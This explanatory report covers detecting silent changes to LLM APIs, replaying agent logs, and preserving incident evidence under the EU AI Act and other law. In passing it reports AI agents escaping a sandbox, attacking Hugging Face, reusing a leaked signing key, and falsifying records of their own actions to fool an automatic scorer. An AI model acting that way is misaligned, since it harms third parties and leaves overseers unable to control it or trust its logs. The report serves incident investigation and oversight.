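In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) mention three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. They propose a way to detect such changes from the first token of the model's answers.

The method uses near-ties, like the one between "Queens" and "New York City". If two tokens are far ahead of all the others, and the model's score for one exceeds its score for the other by g, then at temperature T the software picks the higher-scoring token with probability

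1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When the scores are equal, each token appears half the time. Suppose a small change to the model moves g from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to only 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a few answers are enough. If g had started at 1, the same token would have appeared practically every time at this lower temperature, both before and after the change, and the tester would not have noticed a difference.

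To find near-ties, the method sends random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For most commercial services, this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester records how often each token appears, then repeats the measurement later and compares the results. Chauvin and colleagues report that the method was about as accurate as methods that need the model's token probabilities, and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the text. They tested it on 131 services offering 78 models.

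The method requires a measurement from before the change, so it can't help someone who becomes suspicious only afterwards. It might have helped explain why GPT-5 behaved so differently in the August and October 2025 tests by Kirgis and colleagues, if anyone had been monitoring the model. The method also requires control over the temperature, which the newest version of Anthropic's API does not allow. A positive result shows that something has changed, which could be the model, the prompt or just the chip, but the tester still has to find out whether the change did any harm.

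Other methods test whether a service is running the model it advertises by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy. They therefore work only for models whose weights are available. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends questions that look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest operator who recognised a test could send it to the advertised model. The random inputs used to find near-ties would probably be easy to recognise.

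The company TokenRhythm Technologies looked at a harder case, in which an operator answers only some requests with a cheaper model. Its method, *API-TAIL* (2026), feeds each answer through the advertised model and measures how surprising every token is. A token's surprisal, s, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The method subtracts the surprisal that the model would produce on average at that point, H, adds up the differences over the whole answer and divides by the standard deviation expected for that sum:

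z = Σ(s − H) / √V

Here V is the variance of the sum. A typical answer from the advertised model has a z near 0. Honest operators use different temperatures and prompts, which can make all their answers look slightly unusual. The method therefore first finds the temperature at which the average z is closest to 0, then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. If there are more than honest settings would normally produce, it reports a substitution.

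On 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% per audit. To estimate how often the method catches cheating, the researchers mixed answers from cheaper models into genuine ones. When 10% of answers came from the cheaper model and the audit used 200 requests, the method caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of the 16 combinations tested. The median was 99%. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computation on a graphics chip.

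The three worst results all involved an earlier release of the same model. With short answers, the method caught 33% or 42% of cases, depending on who supplied the older model. With settings closer to ordinary use, it caught 69% when the older model came from one provider and none when it came from the model developer's own platform. Server settings can therefore matter as much as the model. An operator that quietly returns some users to last year's version is making this kind of substitution, so it may be the hardest change to detect from outside. These results come from the method's own developers.

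A false alarm rate of 6.9% is acceptable for one audit, but someone who audited the worst of the honest services every week would have about a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If she acted only when two independent audits in a row raised an alarm, the chance of any given pair misleading her would fall below 0.5%, though she would also miss more real substitutions.

All of these methods test an API, but a product can change while its API stays the same. The 2026 faults in Claude Code did not affect Anthropic's API, so a monitor there would have correctly reported no change. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo instead analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had begun to edit code sooner and after less research. Her findings fit the faults that Anthropic later described, though the company's account does not confirm all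 of them. Records of ordinary work are weaker evidence of a cause than a fixed set of test questions, because the work changes from month to month. But they cover the product people used, and researchers can analyse them after the fault is gone.

### Replaying an agent

An agent is harder to rerun than a chatbot because its tools return different results as the world changes. Suppose a factory's AI purchasing agent orders 500 pumps instead of 50. The log contains 40 steps, each with the text the model received, the tool call it made, the result and the time.

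An investigator can first read the log without running the model. The log shows that at step 31 the agent opened a supplier's page that sold pumps in boxes of 10, and at step 32 it ordered 50 boxes. The log is at least as reliable as any rerun for establishing what happened.

To find out how likely the mistake was, she can reproduce that single decision statistically, which is often the most useful test she can do. She gives the model the exact text it had at step 32 and lets it choose the next action 200 times, with the ordering tool disconnected. If it chooses to order 50 boxes in 60 of those runs, the rate of the mistake at that step is about 30%. She can also change one detail, such as by putting "box of 10" next to the price, and see whether the rate falls.

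The investigator could also rerun the whole task and have software return the recorded result whenever the model makes a recorded call, so that no new order reaches the supplier. This works only while the model repeats its earlier calls. If it has a 98% chance of doing so at each step, a 40-step run has about a 45% chance of matching throughout, and a 200-step run has less than 2%. If the model sends the supplier a query that wasn't in the original run, such as how many pumps are in a box, there is no recorded answer. The investigator then has to stop, invent a reply, or ask the real supplier, whose stock and prices may have changed.

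The log has to contain what the model received, which can differ from what the user saw. For example, a replay of a session affected by Claude Code's deletion bug would not reproduce the fault if it restored the earlier reasoning that the bug had deleted. The replay also has to preserve the session's timing. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a replay that compressed a day's session into ten minutes would not trigger it. The log should also record which model handled each step. Reddit users cited by InfoQ complained that Claude Code passed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in its most detailed logs.

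Replay is a much weaker test of what a corrected agent would do. Suppose a new version of the purchasing agent asks a manager to confirm the quantity at step 12. The old log does not contain the manager's reply, and everything after step 12 follows from not asking. If the software returns the old results anyway, the new version will receive an invoice for an order it never placed. The investigator can conclude that the new version avoids the mistake when given the text from step 32, but to learn whether it would finish the purchase correctly, she needs a simulated factory or a closely supervised trial in the real one.

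The same difficulty weakens the replays that OpenAI relied on before it restored access to its long-running internal model. A recording of the model's escape from its sandbox ends with the route the model found, so it cannot show what the model would have tried next if a safeguard had blocked that route.

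## Whether evidence must be secured before a system is corrected

A replay or a rerun is possible only if someone has kept the right records. Operators are most likely to destroy those records in the first hours of an incident, when they are restarting servers and replacing versions. They could copy everything first, but the faulty system might go on doing harm while they do. The EU's AI Act requires companies to correct a system immediately but also limits how they may alter it after an incident.

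### Articles 20 and 73 of the AI Act

Both articles apply to providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think a system breaks the Act's rules must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

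The European Commission's *Article 73* deals with serious incidents, such as a death. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay. But it must tell the authorities before carrying out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

It is unclear whether an urgent rollback counts as such an investigation. On a narrow reading it doesn't, because an engineer who restores an old version to protect people is correcting the system, not studying it. But the same paragraph requires the provider's investigations to include "corrective action", which suggests that a rollback is part of the investigation. This broader reading also fits the rule's purpose better. On the narrow reading, an engineer who changed one setting to find the cause would have to notify the authorities first, but one who wiped the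 server to restore service would not.

The choice of reading makes little practical difference, because the provider only has to inform the authorities and doesn't need their approval. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report. The provider could satisfy both readings within minutes by sending a short message that describes the incident and the planned rollback. It can also comply with Article 20 by disabling the system, which leaves the weights and configuration unchanged.

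A more serious weakness is that notifying the authority does not preserve the evidence. The authority has seven days to act after receiving a notification. A provider could overwrite the faulty version five minutes after notifying it, and Article 73 does not expressly require the provider to keep a copy. The provider's duty to cooperate with the authorities may imply this requirement, but an engineer in a hurry would have to infer that.

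The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 and advised companies to preserve evidence.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes a single system causes each incident. As an example, they cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to each other until prices rose without explicit coordination. Evidence of such incidents would also be harder to preserve, because if one seller replaced its program, nobody could rerun the interaction, even if the other seller had kept everything.

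### Reporting deadlines and log retention

The Act sets separate incident duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. The table gives the longest time a company may take to report. The limits for high-risk systems come from Article 73, and those for general-purpose models from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| What happened | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
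|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, roughly one that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

For general-purpose models, the developer also has to send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. All these deadlines are far too long to protect evidence that disappears when a server restarts.

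The rules for high-risk systems also have little force yet. Article 73 came into force on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Article 20 takes effect on the same dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. Until then, a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 does not yet apply to any.

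Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 12 will require these systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 will require providers, and the organisations using the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short. The loan applicant in the earlier example complained after a year, by which time the bank could lawfully have deleted the log of her case.

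Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains why it is hard to tell which incidents this covers. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and did not adapt it for models. The definition includes serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damages only data might not count. The Commission's guidelines do include serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

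OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. According to LawAI, it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of software packages. Most of the Hugging Face attack was carried out by an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Act may not cover such models. LawAI argues that the incident was still reportable because GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, took part.

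A developer is unlikely to settle such questions in the first hour of an incident, so it makes sense to preserve the evidence as though a duty to report applied. The developer can delete a copy later but cannot recreate one. Article 55 also has no equivalent of Article 73's limit on altering the system. LawAI has proposed a clearer rule for California that would require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years and let the state examine the systems involved.

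### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a company sells an AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk. Twelve dispatch centres use the system, and it can automatically postpone ambulances for calls it ranks low. The day after the company installs a new version, a centre reports at 09:10 that the system gave a low rank to a call about a man having a stroke. His ambulance came 50 minutes late, and he died.

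At 09:20, an engineer switches off the automatic postponements and hides the rankings. Dispatchers now rank the calls themselves, as they did before they had the system. This removes most of the danger within ten minutes. It changes only two settings, and the engineer writes down their old values and the time.

At 09:25, she suspends automatic log deletion and the software that restarts or removes idle servers. She also takes two of the company's 20 servers out of service without switching them off, to preserve the contents of their memory.

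At 09:30, she takes a storage snapshot, which records the contents of the disks at that moment. This takes seconds, and the service can keep running. The snapshot contains the prompt, settings, database and search index. Copying the snapshot and logs (1.2 terabytes) to separate storage takes 40 minutes at 500 megabytes a second. Neither the AI system nor its usual administrators should have access to that storage, so that they can't alter the copy.

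The company already has the new version's weights in its archive. The engineer still computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file on each server and compares it with the archived file's fingerprint, because a server may not be running the version listed in the release record.

At 10:10, a colleague sends the authority an incomplete first report, which mentions that the company will roll back the system at 10:30. Because someone has died, the company could have taken up to ten days to report. The colleague also asks the dispatch centres to keep their records. As Infor.pl's *AI popełniła poważny błąd* points out, an investigation may have to establish who saw the system's output, how they interpreted it and what they did next. The company's logs may not contain any of this.

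At 10:30, the engineer restores the old version on 18 servers and leaves the other two isolated. At 11:30, she replays the man's call 200 times on each version, away from the live service. Suppose the new version ranks it low 120 times and the old version does so 4 times. This is strong evidence that the update made the mistake more likely, though she doesn't yet know which part of the update caused this. The company turns the rankings back on after the old version passes its tests, but leaves automatic postponement off.

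Copying the evidence delayed the rollback by about 40 minutes, but this put almost nobody at risk because people were ranking the calls. The delay would have been much harder to justify if the company had been unable to switch off the harmful functions. If the centres handled 3,000 calls an hour and the new version dangerously misjudged 1 in 1,000, it would misjudge about two more callers in those 40 minutes. A company that cannot switch off the harmful functions should therefore stop or roll back the system at once, and save only the evidence it can save in seconds.

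Sometimes a limit removes part of the harm. Let h be the harm per hour that remains, t the hours that copying takes, q the increase in the chance of finding the cause if investigators have the evidence, and L the future harm if nobody finds it. Delaying the repair to make a copy is worthwhile when

th < qL

Suppose that copying the evidence takes 40 minutes and raises the chance of finding the cause by 10 percentage points, and that failing to find the cause would do 200 units of harm. Copying then prevents 20 units of harm on average. If the system still causes 5 units of harm an hour, the delay adds about 3.3 units, so the company should copy first. At 60 units an hour, the delay adds 40, and the company should correct the system first. Nobody will know these numbers accurately during an incident, but a rough estimate can show whether the decision is close.

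Preparation can remove most of the conflict. If the company sends its logs to separate storage as it produces them, and records every configuration change, it has very little left to copy when something goes wrong.

### What disappears when a session ends

Even a complete copy of the disks misses what exists only while the system is running.

| Evidence | After the session ends |
|---|---|
| Weights, prompt, settings and database | Survive in the copy |
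| The exact text the model received | Survives only if the operator logged it in full |
| Which requests the server processed together | Lost unless the operator logged it |
| Temporary files and programs that an agent created | Usually lost when its container closes |
| The model's intermediate calculations | Lost, but investigators can recompute them approximately |

For the emergency-call system, little evidence would probably be lost, because each call is short and a good log would contain the whole text. More could be lost with an agent that has been working for two days. It may have written notes to a temporary folder, started programs and left half-finished files, none of which necessarily appear in its conversation log.

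The operator can often avoid these losses by pausing a session instead of ending it. Software can freeze a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a larger one, and save its memory to disk. Copying the memory of the AI chips is harder. A paused agent can't act, but programs it started elsewhere may continue, so the operator should also revoke its credentials. Letting a dangerous agent keep working so that investigators can watch it would be much riskier, and they would learn little that they couldn't learn from a frozen copy and a good log.

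### The records of the Hugging Face incident

Outsiders know a good deal about the July 2026 break-in because several organisations kept records. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced stolen credentials, but it also had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused to analyse the log because it contained real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

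Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from the log, and wrote on 16 July that it didn't know which model had been involved. It later published a fuller account of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, which is quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company had recovered the actions from logs in a sandbox the agents had used and matched them with its own platform's logs. Together, the two sets of logs are better evidence than either alone, because an attacker would have had to falsify both consistently.

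Even before the break-in, when OpenAI took its package server offline on 5 July, it saved the server's storage before rebuilding the server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild wiped the agents' message board as a side effect. Saving the storage first was right, but it did not prevent the premature restart two days later. Preserved evidence can improve a decision to restart only if someone examines it before deciding.

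Preservation was more useful on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had found files that agents had stored with an outside service, and they copied the files before removing them. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the copies and therefore contacted the company. The two companies then compared records and realised they were investigating the same incident. They would probably have discovered this eventually, but deleting the files without copying them could have delayed it.

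Leaving the originals in place would also have been dangerous, because other agents could have reused them, as some had reused an abandoned signing key the day before. Once responders have copied such material, they should remove or disable the originals.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best outside view of the incident. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning. OpenAI had copied the board on 20 July, the same day it disabled the repositories that agents were using for messages.

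To check how complete these records were, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, the records included only a little over 90% of the activity because most transcripts had small gaps, some of them caused by containers resetting during the work. This is high coverage for such a chaotic incident, but the gaps confirm that resetting a container can erase part of an agent's history even when the operator keeps transcripts.

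In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler ones. The falsification was apparently meant to fool an automatic scorer, not human investigators, but a false record could mislead both. An operator should therefore record an agent's actions in at least one place the agent can't influence, such as the network equipment its traffic passes through.

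The transcripts also lacked a timestamp for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate them. Recording them as the actions happened would have been much easier.

Wijk and colleagues also had no access to the main model. OpenAI had preserved its weights but locked them away, and said that its own researchers could not use the model either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could not attempt a statistical reproduction by rerunning the model with different instructions and measuring how often it would join an attack.

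The three investigators also had far too much material to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and its analysis tended to follow the agents' own view of what they were doing. Since agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Another developer's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read confidential records.

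Better preservation of evidence would not have filled the report's other gaps. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained.

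According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. The model's checkpoints and training records have to last at least that long. OpenAI has moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, so such an investigation may still be possible if the company allows it.

### Duties to delete evidence

Keeping evidence can conflict with the law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have their personal data erased. The exceptions cover data that a company needs to comply with a legal obligation or to deal with legal claims. The company with the emergency-call system could probably use them to keep the dead man's call, even if another person on the recording asked for its deletion. It would have a much weaker case for keeping every call it has processed.

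A narrower copy would often be enough. The company could keep all calls from the day the new version was running, and a random sample of earlier calls for comparison. It could also remove names, restrict access and set a date for deletion. However, removing details may destroy evidence. For example, if the system misjudged callers because of their accents, investigators would need the recordings, because a transcript would not show the problem.

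US regulators have gone further and ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models developed with its users' photos. In December 2023, the commission reached a similar settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and the models or algorithms developed from them.

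Destroying a model prevents the company from profiting from data it should not have used, but it also prevents anyone from measuring the system's errors again. In a case like Rite Aid's, someone wrongly accused of theft might later want to show how often the system made such mistakes. A regulator could protect both interests by having independent experts test the model and publish the results before it is destroyed. The regulator could also keep a sealed copy until the deadline for lawsuits has passed, though it would then have to protect sensitive data that the company had no right to use.

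A copyright case against OpenAI shows how much a broad preservation order can affect people outside the dispute. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing the company, suspected that users who had obtained their articles through ChatGPT were deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep those of ordinary ChatGPT users. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's business service.

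OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. In October 2025, the judge approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved and those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November, the judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

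The later order suggests that investigators of a common fault may not need every chat. A random sample of 20 million chats has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything that happens once in 6.7 million chats. But a sample would probably miss the one chat that harmed a particular person. An operator investigating a fault should therefore preserve the chats that people have complained about, as well as a random sample of the rest.

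### Changes authorised in advance

Regulated companies may also delay a correction because changing an approved product can require permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reduces this delay for medical devices by approving predetermined change control plans. In 2022, Congress gave the agency the power to approve these plans, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on plans for AI devices.

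A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company that makes software for finding tumours in scans could retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the new version if it meets the accuracy specified in the plan.

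The EU's AI Act has a similar but narrower provision. Under Article 43, a high-risk system that continues to learn after its release does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified during the original one.

These plans work well for improvements that the manufacturer can describe beforehand, but they help much less with unforeseen faults, because the manufacturer can't specify those repairs in advance. Suppose the tumour software starts missing tumours because a hospital's new computer system compresses the images. If the plan covers only retraining for new scanners, it does not authorise a change in how the software reads compressed images.

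Some corrections do not depend on the cause of the fault, though. A plan could specify how to switch off a function or return to a particular earlier version, and which tests that version must pass. The manufacturer could then take these steps after almost any fault while it developed a repair and sought permission for it. The FDA's decision on whether to authorise such a plan would depend on the device, since returning to an old version also has risks.

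In the United States, manufacturers can sometimes make urgent corrections without waiting for a plan. When a manufacturer corrects a medical device to reduce a risk to health, FDA rules generally require it to report the correction within 10 working days of starting it. This protects patients quickly, but neither this rule nor the EU's duty to inform the authorities ensures that the manufacturer saves the faulty version first.

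A change plan could also settle that. Its approved rollback procedure could begin with a storage snapshot and a copy of the logs, and name the person who may skip the longer copy when waiting would endanger patients. The regulator would have reviewed the order of these steps before the incident, so the engineers would not have to interpret the law during it. The plan would still have to specify what to save, and an unforeseen fault may depend on something nobody thought to include.
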